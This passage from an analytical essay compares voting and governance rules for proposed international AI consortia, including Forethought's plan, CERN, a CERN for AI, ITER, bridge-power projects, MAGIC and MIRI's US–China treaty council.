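Partly for that reason, the draft treaty is an interim arrangement. Definitive terms would follow within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever came first. The treaty defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when a system had met that definition. Forethought argues that nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and that people will do better after more thought and with AGI's help. Interim terms also helped Intelsat's founders agree quickly by letting them postpone their hardest disputes.

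The clause is weaker than it looks because, like Intelsat's interim agreement, it sets a deadline but does not end the old terms if the members fail to agree on new ones. If the new terms counted as a treaty amendment, they would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them. MacAskill has elsewhere recommended that institutions of this kind be reauthorised after a set period. Such a rule would put more pressure on the member that benefits from delay.

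Five years is also a long time in the scenario that worries Forethought most, where the first project could gain an unchallengeable lead soon after AGI. The United States' allies in Intelsat could count on the American lead shrinking, but Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance in AI is growing.

### Doubts and objections

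MacAskill tentatively thinks this kind of consortium is the best feasible option. His main worries are that it would be an unusual form of government, that bureaucracy would lead to worse decisions, and that it would concentrate more power than well-regulated private development. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have relatively muted effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems safe. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly.

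He also concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative of most of the world's people and unjust to them, but argues that it may be the only feasible alternative to one nation deciding everything.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, reported that people on Twitter had called the plan dystopian because it would put the United States in charge and remove its competitors. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension" and called it the main worry about such a project. He replied that in a world where a consortium formed, the alternative would probably have been an American project, and that five democracies were unlikely all to become authoritarian. This reply should satisfy someone who expects Washington to take over AI development, but someone who expects several companies to keep competing can still object that the consortium would create the monopoly.

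One participant in an online discussion of the proposal disputed that private competition is safer, arguing that a single company might pull ahead. Even if several companies remained equally advanced, their chief executives might all be American and have similar politics, and so could be a closer clique than the heads of several governments.

Another commenter called the voting scheme a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, saying they would hold 67 per cent of the votes. That figure is wrong because it also includes the shares of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. But the nine founders together would have just over two-thirds of the votes, enough to pass any major decision even if every later member objected. The commenter doubted that China, Europe, South America or the Middle East would accept this. The proposal offers outsiders a share of the profits and promises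 to respect their sovereignty, which might make the arrangement tolerable to them but would give them no control over it.

In a separate discussion of the 2025 report, the main objection was security. A reader thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology leaking from a project with many member states, and that this could be reason enough to reject the plan. The reply proposed a small membership, strict security rules for contractors, and distributing encrypted pieces of the model weights among the founders. It added that members would have less reason to build their own frontier AI, and that some spread of the technology might usefully prevent one group from holding all the power. The last point is hard to reconcile with a plan whose benefits depend largely on a monopoly.

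In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) rejects the need for a new international body and proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AGI companies. He argues that this would be more practical and inclusive than an Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI is near, because it relies on existing property law. Foreign governments could buy voting shares, possibly capped at about 20 per cent for any one country, and private shareholders could vote too.

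Bostrom supports the claim about inclusiveness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when everyone has an equal share to 1 when one person has everything. He gives a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, and 0.96 for an American national project even if every American had an equal stake. He does not calculate a figure for an Intelsat-style consortium, which would include the citizens of at least eight more countries.

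If the company were American, the US government would not need a majority of the shares to control what it released. The government could block a product or halt development through ordinary law, and foreign shareholders would have no vote on that decision.

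## The case for equal votes: CERN and the plans for a CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, is the usual model for people who do not want any one government to own an AGI consortium. Germany pays a fifth of CERN's member contributions and has one of 25 votes. In practice, large contributors have more influence than their votes suggest, and the most detailed plan for a "CERN for AI" does not give members equal votes.

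### How CERN's Council votes

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) puts a Council in charge. Each member state sends up to two delegates and has one vote. The Council sets policy, approves research programmes, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the laboratory and may not take instructions from any government.

The number of states that must agree depends on the decision. The procedural rules of CERN (2023) list the thresholds.

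| Threshold | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| Every member state | Admitting a member, amending the Convention |
| Two-thirds of all member states | New research programmes, the Director-General, staff rules, the scale of contributions, expelling a member |
| Two-thirds of the states voting | The annual budget |
| Simple majority of the states voting | Everything else |

CERN has 25 members in 2026, up from 23 until recently, so a two-thirds majority of all members requires 17 votes, and nine members can block it. Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against when the threshold is two-thirds of all members, but does not count when the threshold refers only to those voting. Any member can veto an admission or an amendment. The Council sometimes requires consensus where the Convention does not, for instance when it admits associate members.

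Members choose which programmes to join, but must take part in at least one of the basic ones. They pay only for the programmes they join and generally vote only on those. A programme decision that needs the support of two-thirds of all members also needs the support of two-thirds of the states taking part in that programme.

CERN's members contribute in proportion to their national income. For the 2018 contributions, CERN averaged each member's net national income for 2013 to 2015, converted into Swiss francs (*Scale of Contributions 2018*, 2017). A country whose economy suddenly grew faster than the others would therefore pay more only several years later. The Council revised the details of the method in December 2025, and CERN lists the resulting shares for 2026.

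| Member | Share of contributions, 2026 (per cent) | Share of votes (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 15.1 | 4 |
| France | 13.0 | 4 |
| Italy | 9.6 | 4 |
| Spain | 7.0 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 5.1 | 4 |
| The other 19 members | 29.8 | 76 |

On these figures, the 17 members that pay least could approve a new research programme while supplying only 22.7 per cent of the money. The nine that pay least, which supply 5.8 per cent, could block one. The six that pay most supply 70 per cent but could neither approve nor block a programme on their own.

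CERN's founders also limited how much any state could pay. The original text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), capped each member's share of the basic programme at 25 per cent. The treaty could take effect once seven states that together paid at least 75 per cent had ratified it, and Switzerland had to be one of them because it was to be the host. Because of the cap, no state except Switzerland could block the treaty alone by staying out. Amendments that took effect in 1971 removed the fixed cap and let the Council set one for each programme instead. Once the Council has set a cap, any state taking part in that programme can veto a change to it.

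Votes are equal only among full members. Associate members contribute and attend many meetings, but cannot take part in formal votes. India, an associate, pays 18.9 million Swiss francs in 2026, more than 11 of the full members do, including Estonia, which pays 2.1 million.

### What the large payers won in 1994

In June 1994 the Council had to decide whether to build the Large Hadron Collider, a project that would commit the members for about 20 years. CERN (1994) reported that 17 of the 19 members voted in favour, while Germany and Britain said they were not yet ready to vote. Five of the 17 states still had to confirm their votes with their governments, which left 12 firm votes, one short of the 13 needed for a new programme. The Council kept the session open.

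Baroness Blatch, a British education minister, explained in Hansard (1994) that the two governments wanted a financial settlement, in particular an extra contribution from CERN's host states, France and Switzerland.

Germany and Britain largely got what they wanted. The Council approved the collider by consensus in December 1994, and the announcement from CERN (1994) included voluntary contributions from both host countries. The Council also held Germany's share at 22.5 per cent until the end of 1998 and spared all members inflation increases for three years. Neither Germany nor Britain had a veto, but the other members would have struggled to pay for the machine without them, and the Convention allows any member to leave with between one and two years' notice.

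At the same meeting the Council adopted a new double majority rule for some financial matters, which go first to the Finance Committee, where every member also has one vote. The committee's recommendation now needed the support of a majority of states and of states that together paid 70 per cent of the contributions. A draft resolution from CERN had proposed two-thirds of contributions, so that financial decisions would have enough support "in terms of budgetary contributions". The draft was meant to replace an earlier resolution on the same procedure, so the idea was older than the dispute over the collider.

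Under the committee's current terms of reference (CERN, 2022), a recommendation on the budget needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting. The states in favour must also supply 70 per cent of the contributions of the states present, with abstentions counted as votes against, and 51 per cent of all contributions.

If every member attends, states that together pay more than 30 per cent can therefore block a budget recommendation. Germany can do this with Britain, France or Italy, but not alone, and no pair without Germany can. Other matters, such as the scale of contributions, need only the 51 per cent. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5 per cent, just too little to block those, but they could do so with Slovakia, which pays half a per cent.

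The Council still decides by the number of states alone. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) went to the committee and the Council in June 2026. The committee needed a majority of the states voting and 51 per cent of the money, while the Council needed only the majority of states. If a proposal requires the committee's recommendation and the committee refuses to give it, the Council discusses the proposal and sends it back. If the committee refuses again, the Council may vote anyway.

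The large contributors can therefore delay a budget but cannot formally veto it. The smaller members could in principle overrule them, but the budget would then depend on money from states that had twice opposed it. The 1994 negotiations suggest that the smaller members would prefer to compromise.

### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN-like institution for AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, including cutting-edge systems. The report estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. By comparison, CERN's members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs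 a year.

A Member Representative Board of political representatives, one from each country, would have the final say. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that AI is now so political that governments would seek influence through back doors if the board looked neutral. The board would:

- appoint the Executive Director and replace them if necessary
- choose the first members of two independent expert boards that would advise it
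- set the terms of membership and oversee expansion
- approve major decisions on scaling up programmes and releasing models
- approve the safety and security framework, and a plan for changing the institution's own governance as AI advances

The Executive Director would make everyday decisions, pick the rest of the leadership team and report to the board every quarter. Petropoulos and colleagues want to limit the board's influence over funding for individual programmes, because governments might favour projects that help their own industries.

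Votes on the board "could be partly weighted" by each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The blueprint does not specify the weights or the threshold. As an illustration, if CERN's current members allocated half the votes equally and half in proportion to contributions, Germany would have 12.2 per cent of the votes instead of 4 per cent. If major decisions needed two-thirds of the weighted vote, the four largest contributors could together block them, whereas under CERN's rules it takes nine states to block a decision that needs two-thirds of all members.

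The Commission might also have a seat, with a tie-breaking vote. That vote would matter only for ordinary decisions, because a tied proposal that needs a supermajority fails. The EU would be one of the main funders, but the blueprint ties voting weight to each country's investment, so the EU would apparently get no additional votes for its own funding.

The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at two levels. Full members would pay substantially more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would take part only in less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. The rules might require members to respect democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members.

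Strategic decisions, including changes to expansion policy, could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders. The founders' vote is meant to let them protect the original mission, and it would give them a permanent advantage over states that joined later. The founders would negotiate the exact threshold.

| | CERN | The blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per member | Partly weighted by investment |
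| Representatives | Each state appoints its own | Each state nominates one, whom a supermajority must approve |
| Special votes for founders | None | A separate supermajority on strategic decisions |
| Results | Open to all | Access depends on membership level, with some models licensed to trusted companies |
| Discipline | Expulsion by two-thirds of members for failing to meet obligations | Suspension of votes, restricted access or expulsion |
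| Legal form | Its own treaty | A Joint Undertaking under EU law |

Despite the name, the blueprint differs from CERN on nearly every rule about who decides. Some of the changes make it harder for one state to obstruct the rest. Petropoulos and colleagues cite Russia's veto at the United Nations as a warning, and their plan omits the veto that every CERN member holds over admitting new members.

Other changes could weaken a state that disagrees with the majority. At CERN each government chooses its own representatives, but under the blueprint the other members could reject its choice. They could also expel a member for "deliberate obstruction" of the mission. The blueprint does not define the term, and a small country that repeatedly voted against releasing a model might reasonably fear expulsion. A charter could reduce this risk by stating that a vote never counts as obstruction.

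### What the EU has set up so far

Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can combine money from the EU, national governments and companies. They also like that its governance is flexible, that it can offer competitive salaries and admit countries outside the EU, and that the EU can create one quickly. Their example is EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys and runs European supercomputers. It started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, and Britain has since joined. A treaty organisation like CERN would probably take years to set up.

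EuroHPC's voting rules differ greatly from one state, one vote. Petropoulos and colleagues name it as a body that already uses rules similar to theirs for some decisions, with votes partly weighted by investment. The EU is a member alongside the participating states, whereas only states vote at CERN. The EU's 2021 regulation also distinguishes the EU's share of computing time from the rest, and EuroHPC sets the conditions for allocating that share.

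EuroHPC also shows that an institution needs more than voting rules to work. It had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, and Petropoulos and colleagues attribute its administrative problems to unclear governance. They want the founding rules of a CERN for AI to specify which hiring decisions belong to the board and which to the Executive Director.

The EU's AI Factories programme gives start-ups and academic researchers access to computing power. Petropoulos and colleagues consider it useful, but too small and too dispersed to develop frontier AI. They add that it lacks a focused research strategy and governance designed for increasingly capable and autonomous systems.

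RAISE, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025, is a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and researchers to promote AI in science. It began with about €107 million, roughly a three-hundredth of the sum in the blueprint. Neither programme gives governments a joint vote on how to build or release a frontier model, the power a CERN for AI would need to share out.

### Equal votes with a dominant member

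Equal votes have two main attractions. They give small states a reason to join, because even a country that pays very little has a real say. CERN grew from 19 members in 1994 to 22 in 2018 and 25 in 2026, though access to its machines may have attracted the newcomers more than the votes did. The second attraction is shared ownership, which Petropoulos and colleagues expect to make countries more willing to adopt the AI systems they help to develop.

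Equal votes also prevent any member from running the project alone. In Forethought's plan, the United States could make ordinary decisions with its own 52 per cent of the vote. If the same nine founders had one vote each and all of them voted, an ordinary decision would need five votes. Under Forethought's simple model of authoritarian leaders, the chance that five particular leaders all have authoritarian ambitions would be 0.03 per cent. The model understates the risk, but equal votes would extend the protection of needing several countries to agree to the decisions that Forethought leaves to the United States.

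CERN has never had a member as far ahead of the others as the United States is in AI. Its largest contributor supplies a fifth of the funding, and the next two supply nearly as much. The United States was not a member in 1994 and negotiated its part in the Large Hadron Collider from outside. CERN's record therefore shows that equal votes can work among countries of roughly similar strength, but it offers little evidence about a group where one member supplies most of the hardware.

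One answer is to copy CERN's original cap on contributions along with its equal votes. If no member could pay more than 25 per cent of the budget, the leading state could not dominate it, and the others could more easily continue if that state left. But the others would have to pay the remaining 75 per cent. Their share of the leading training run that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 would be about $5 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. Their share of the trillion-dollar run that MacAskill expects by the end of the decade would be $750 billion. The case for equal votes is therefore much stronger if frontier AI stays relatively cheap.

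Without a ceiling, the charter could also count votes by financial contribution, as CERN did for its Finance Committee. If the leading state paid half the bill, a rule requiring 70 per cent of contributions would let it block a budget but not pass one alone. Partial weighting could have a similar effect. In a group of 26 members where half the votes were divided equally and half in proportion to contributions, a state that paid half the bill would have 26.9 per cent of the votes. It could block a decision alone if the threshold were 75 per cent, but not if it were two-thirds.

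A second objection is that a member could lose more by being outvoted in an AGI consortium than at CERN. CERN's Convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, so a member that loses a vote still gets them. An AGI consortium would have to keep its most capable models secure, and its board would decide who could use them and for what. An outvoted member could lose a great deal of money or a military advantage. A leading state would therefore have more reason to refuse equal votes, and to leave if the others used theirs against it.

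Supporters can reply that small states would face the same danger. These states need little protection when the results are public, but far more when a majority could deny them access to the technology. That is a good reason for them to want equal votes, but it does not give the leading state a reason to agree.

Even if it did agree, equal votes would not remove its influence. Germany and Britain won their concessions in 1994 because the other members needed their money. A state that owned most of the consortium's chips could make a much stronger threat. To limit that threat, the charter would have to cap each member's share of both the computing capacity and the budget, and the other members would need to build their own data centres.

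## The case for a consortium without the United States or China

Bridge powers could also leave the leading state out and pool their own money, chips and researchers. Several plans published since August 2025 propose this, but they focus much more on resources than on votes.

### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write that a bridge power risks dependency if it relies on foreign AI and weakness if it does not. Seven months after they published, foreign users lost access to two American models. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026).

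A country could instead use open models, whose weights anyone can download. Abecassis and colleagues accept that these may suit many businesses, since some trailed the best closed models by only about three months. But licences can forbid military use, and governments will probably stop developers from releasing models dangerous enough to serve as weapons, which would widen the gap between open and closed models.

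The blueprint's best evidence for pooling resources is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of the 87 have left for American institutions, so the figure shows that the talent exists but not that it would move to a consortium. For computing power, the blueprint counts Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 chips, and five planned EU "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. Members could also share the cost of having experts label training data.

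### Who would vote

The blueprint assigns no seats or votes. Member states would oversee appointed leaders, who would have enough freedom to act quickly. Participation would have several levels, from founding members to research partners. The founders would settle everything else, including whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Licensing rights might be equal or depend on contributions. The missing voting rule matters because a majority could use these decisions against a minority.

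*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers jointly create a business, the Public AI Company. It would follow the example of Airbus, which European governments created by combining national aircraft industries that were too small to compete with the American manufacturers. The paper names ten middle powers, including Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain. Each would nominate at least one organisation, such as the French company Mistral or the Japanese public laboratory RIKEN. These organisations would train models together, then adapt and run them at home. Tan and colleagues doubt that a CERN for AI would work, because research consortia have limited access to capital and the wrong incentives for making products.

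The company would start with four laboratories and choose its structure later, perhaps a merger, a cooperative or a federation. Tan and colleagues do not specify voting weights either, but they rule out permanent national quotas for contributions, to reduce the risk of political capture. If votes were based on contributions, ruling out permanent quotas would also prevent a founder from keeping its original voting share indefinitely.

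Two plans from 2026 go further. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes what a serious attempt to reach the frontier would require, though he doubts that governments will make one. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but Leicht thinks they depend too much on Washington to be reliable members. The founding researchers would run the company, and each country would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it. Members would commit most of their resources in advance and forfeit them if they left.

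The Brookings plan, which would begin with Europe, Japan and South Korea, has the clearest voting principle. Major allocations would need a supermajority, so that no member could "dominate or hold out".

| Plan | Seats | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Not set | Left to the founders |
| Tan and colleagues | Not set | Not set |
| Leicht | One czar per country, as a go-between | Not set for the core; no full voting rights for outside funders |
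| Brookings | Not set | A supermajority for major allocations, with no figure |

The Brookings principle implies that the largest member can hold at most a third of the votes if decisions need a two-thirds majority, or a quarter if they need 75 per cent. Brookings also proposes that members' rights to shared infrastructure and intellectual property match what they contribute. If a charter allocated votes the same way, a member that paid for more than a third of the project would exceed either limit.

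Governments have so far chosen looser arrangements than a consortium. Canada and Germany have agreed to form a Sovereign Technology Alliance to coordinate their work (ICT Business, *Canada and Germany Step Up AI Cooperation*). In October 2026, Canada committed up to $1.6 billion to the Canadian developer Cohere (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). The investment gives Canada equity in Cohere but does not create a joint vote with other governments.

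Canada does not seem set on excluding the United States either. It welcomed the US-led coalition that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed at the G7 summit in June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The meeting produced nothing binding.

### The European Union as the largest member

Without the United States, the EU would probably be the dominant member. Leicht's core group consists of the EU, Canada and Australia, and the EU's economy is several times as large as the other two combined. If every country had one vote, EU states would hold 27 of the 29 votes. If the EU joined as a single member with one vote, Canada and Australia could outvote it. If votes were weighted by economic size, the EU could pass almost anything alone.

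The EU takes part in the ITER fusion project through Euratom, its atomic energy community, and hosts the reactor in France. Forethought gives the EU 45.6 per cent of ITER's votes, but that figure is the EU's share of construction costs, which Forethought used because it could not find the ITER Council's voting rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) describes the draft rules that the parties had endorsed, which give the EU a much smaller share of the votes.

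| | Construction | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| EU share of costs | About 45 per cent | 34 per cent |
| EU votes | 3 of 9 | 6 of 20 |
| Other members' votes | 1 each | Japan and the US 3 each; China, India, South Korea and Russia 2 each |
| Needed to pass | 6 votes | 11 votes from at least four members |
| EU voting power (Banzhaf index) | 38 per cent | 28 per cent |

Under these rules the EU needs three partners to pass a decision in either phase, and it has no veto. During construction the other six members have exactly the six votes they need to overrule it. With votes in proportion to costs and a simple majority, the EU would have had about 84 per cent of the voting power. The Commission wrote that the system reflected contributions without giving any member a predominant position, and the arithmetic supports this. In the operating phase, the third vote for Japan and the United States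 gives them no more voting power, because members with two votes are decisive just as often.

The weighted votes apply only when members fail to reach consensus on a matter that does not require unanimity. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity on matters including the voting system and the total budget, but the annual budget and schedule updates can pass by weighted vote.

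The EU has one special power as ITER's host, because decisions on safety and licensing need its agreement. In return, it gives up the right to withdraw. A country that hosted an AGI consortium's main data centre could demand the same power, and the same restriction would suit a consortium whose largest member might otherwise threaten to leave.

### Unanimity and delay at ITER

The clearest delay came before ITER had any voting rules, when every party had to agree on a site. A stand-off between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan had begun by December 2003 and lasted until June 2005.

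In return for hosting the reactor, the EU promised €339 million for joint research in Japan and support for a Japanese Director-General. It also let Japanese suppliers provide parts of the EU's contribution worth about 10 per cent of construction costs, and accepted a larger Japanese share of the staff. The need for unanimity thus gave Japan, which would pay a tenth of the costs, a strong position against the EU, which would pay nearly half.

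If the cost of the leading training run grows 2.4-fold a year, as Abecassis and colleagues assume, it would almost quadruple in eighteen months. They also want only a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, so some members would have to accept not hosting one. Brookings reports that EU countries already compete over where to put computing capacity.

ITER's later delays are harder to blame on unanimity. The project once aimed to produce its first plasma in 2020. In 2016 the Council endorsed moving that date to December 2025, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that members still had to approve the new schedule, in some cases through their budget authorities. The reactor was still under construction in 2026.

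ITER's members supply more than 80 per cent of construction resources in kind, divided into about 90 packages, so a late component from one country can delay the rest under any voting rule. Tan and colleagues blame wavering political and financial commitment. The project can also recover under the same treaty. In November 2025 its Director-General reported that it was somewhat ahead of its current schedule and spending less than expected, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

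### American influence from outside

The United States could restrain a bridge-power consortium without being a member. Abecassis and colleagues want members to own their computing capacity, but concede that this depends on continued access to chips, many of which American companies sell. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings suggests as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

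Brookings expects Washington to object, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences or by using security ties to discourage members. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. According to the draft, joining Pax Silica was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with it. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. The apparent target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a bridge-power consortium.

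Leicht would respond to a chip embargo by withholding supplies that American developers need, such as European chip-making machines. Brookings thinks presenting these supplies as a weapon would invite the confrontation the members want to avoid. Either way, an American embargo could damage the project more than a vote against it by most of its members.

### Costs and rankings in 2026

The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and the leading computing cluster $5.7 billion. Staying at the frontier costs far more than one run and one cluster. Leicht says that Anthropic alone pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster from its rival xAI, and roughly estimates that a bridge-power project would cost $500 billion over four years. That includes $275–300 billion for about three million chips and the data centres to house them, and $80 billion to keep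 the support of voters and industries.

Public funding is far below this level. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for at least €20 billion from investors. The first should open around mid-2028, although the blueprint had expected five by 2027. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. As Leicht points out, much of the capacity this funds serves paying customers, which a new consortium would not yet have.

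The models are also behind. Abecassis and colleagues cite Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that clever design could bring a developer close to the frontier for less money. Leicht replies that the low cost figures quoted for Chinese models leave out experiments and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work, and judges that neither Mistral nor Cohere has come close to the frontier. South Korea produced eight of the notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings considers this striking given Korea's resources, but does not rate the Korean models as equal to the best American and Chinese ones.

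Abecassis and colleagues answer that a partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to have influence. They argue that having a good model would raise members' productivity, strengthen their armed forces and improve their position in negotiations over AI rules. Even a failed attempt would leave members with researchers, data and infrastructure. But Abecassis and colleagues also write that only frontier-competitive models would reduce dependency and weakness, so their answer applies only to a consortium that stays close behind the leaders.

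Leicht thinks even a steady second place would be a poor investment, because a weaker substitute would not protect anyone if Washington withheld its best systems, and importing those systems would be cheaper if it did not. Brookings proposes that members concentrate on AI for critical infrastructure and industry, where buyers care who controls the system. Chatham House similarly recommends strategic partnerships and investment in skills and research.

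Leicht's argument leaves out temporary interruptions like the one in June 2026, when a model several months behind would have been much better than none. A consortium that aimed only to provide such a backup would cost less, so its smaller members could afford a larger share of the cost. That would make it easier to keep the EU's share of the votes below a third.

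## The case for one worldwide AGI body

A consortium of bridge powers would have to compete with the United States and China, either of which could keep developing AI while the consortium's members argued about safety. A worldwide body, open to every country, would remove this competition by holding the sole right to develop advanced AI. Supporters of such a body have written far more about what it should forbid than about how its members would vote.

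### MAGIC

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single facility that would be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collective.

Exclusivity means that only the consortium could train a model with more than a set amount of computation. The suggested limit is 10^24 operations. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs, check on one another, and withhold advanced chips from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

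Inside the facility, researchers would first build systems no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. They would slowly move on to stronger systems if they succeeded, and stop and wait for new ideas if they failed. The facility would have no internet connection. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, risk prison for leaking secrets and promise not to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

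The collective part is a treaty that any country could join. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on. Economic gains from general-purpose systems would come later.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that openness makes secrets harder to keep. They propose broad participation in the ban but would limit who takes part in the most advanced research. A country could sign the treaty, enforce the limits and receive the benefits without having any scientists at the facility. The facility would select researchers for expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and aim for international representation where possible. It would also vet results before sharing them, even with researchers from member states, because a method that improves small models might make the largest ones dangerous.

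This creates two classes of member. If governments had to vote on whether a system was safe, those without scientists inside would depend on the others for information, however many votes they held.

### What MAGIC leaves undecided

The MAGIC paper does not specify seats, votes or thresholds. Someone would still have to decide when to lower the limit on computation, when a system was safe enough to extend, who could enter the facility and what counted as an equitable share of the benefits. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the proposal, promises "democratic oversight" and would let innovation proceed once world leaders and AI experts determine that it is safe. "World leaders" could mean a majority of leaders, all of them, or the leaders of a few powerful states.

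The choice would determine whether MAGIC limited the leading state. Suppose all 193 United Nations members joined and the United States held 72 per cent of the compute, Epoch AI's estimate of the US share of capacity added since 2022.

| Voting rule | Could the United States pass a decision alone? | Could it block one alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two-thirds to pass | No | No |
| Votes in proportion to compute, two-thirds to pass | Yes | Yes |
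| Unanimity | No | Yes |

The first rule would require 129 states to approve a decision, so any 65 could block it. The second would give the other 192 members no formal influence. All three rules are compatible with the MAGIC paper.

Few plans of the time were more specific. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted that people had rarely tried to draft concrete terms, and offered a draft treaty for a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, published a design with the usual organs of an international agency: a General Assembly, an Executive Council, a Scientific Advisory Board and an Ethics and Equity Commission. Another submission to the Institute's "Call for proposed designs" would let all states join on equal terms, but would allow for conceding substantially more voting weight as a compromise.

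*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three stages. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep those measures from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. The world would concentrate on the science needed for powerful AI under human control only after that. This order lowers the stakes of the first votes, because governments would already have banned the most dangerous work at home, but a later vote on lifting the ban would be harder.

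The plan includes a joint research body called GUARD. One reader suggested that industry might accept it more readily if GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions. If the shares carried votes, rich investors could gain influence over a body meant to represent the world, so a charter would have to separate ownership from control.

### A council of two

The most detailed voting rules come from a plan to stop superintelligence from being built. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit suggested for MAGIC, and require approval for those above 10^22. Forethought's draft would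 set its first limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's ban.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only when both agreed. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which would run the monitoring. Each Council member could also veto the Technical Body's decisions. Even a permitted training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

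Other countries would have duties but no votes on the Council. The two members could invite some of them to join a debate and see sensitive information. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which is far larger and mostly elected. They defend having only two members by arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries, and that rules are easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. They expect that other powerful states may join the Council later.

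The United States and China would each have half the votes, and no other country would have any. This restrains the leading state more than Forethought's plan does, since the United States could decide nothing without China. It could also make both countries' privileges permanent. According to MIRI's *Summary*, amendments need a consensus of the Council, so either country could apparently keep a third country from gaining a vote.

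A deadlock would do less harm here than in a body that had to build something, because the ban would stay in force, though it might become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, with the limit unchanged, a permitted run could match one that originally needed 27 times as much computation. This is partly why they want to restrict research. In an emergency, the Director-General could tighten the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both Council members approved it.

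Enforcement against the two leading members, the United States and China, is the weakest part of the draft treaty. The Council would decide whether a state had broken the agreement, and if the consensus rule applied to that decision too, the accused state could block the finding. Each country's intelligence services would keep monitoring the other, so the United States might learn of a Chinese violation but be unable to get the Council to confirm it. The treaty would still permit sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military action.

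A country leaving the body would have to give a year's notice and cooperate with steps to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. This would weaken a leading state's threat to leave and withdraw its chips more than any exit clause in the AGI consortium plans would. However, the United States or China might be able to veto those steps while still on the Council.

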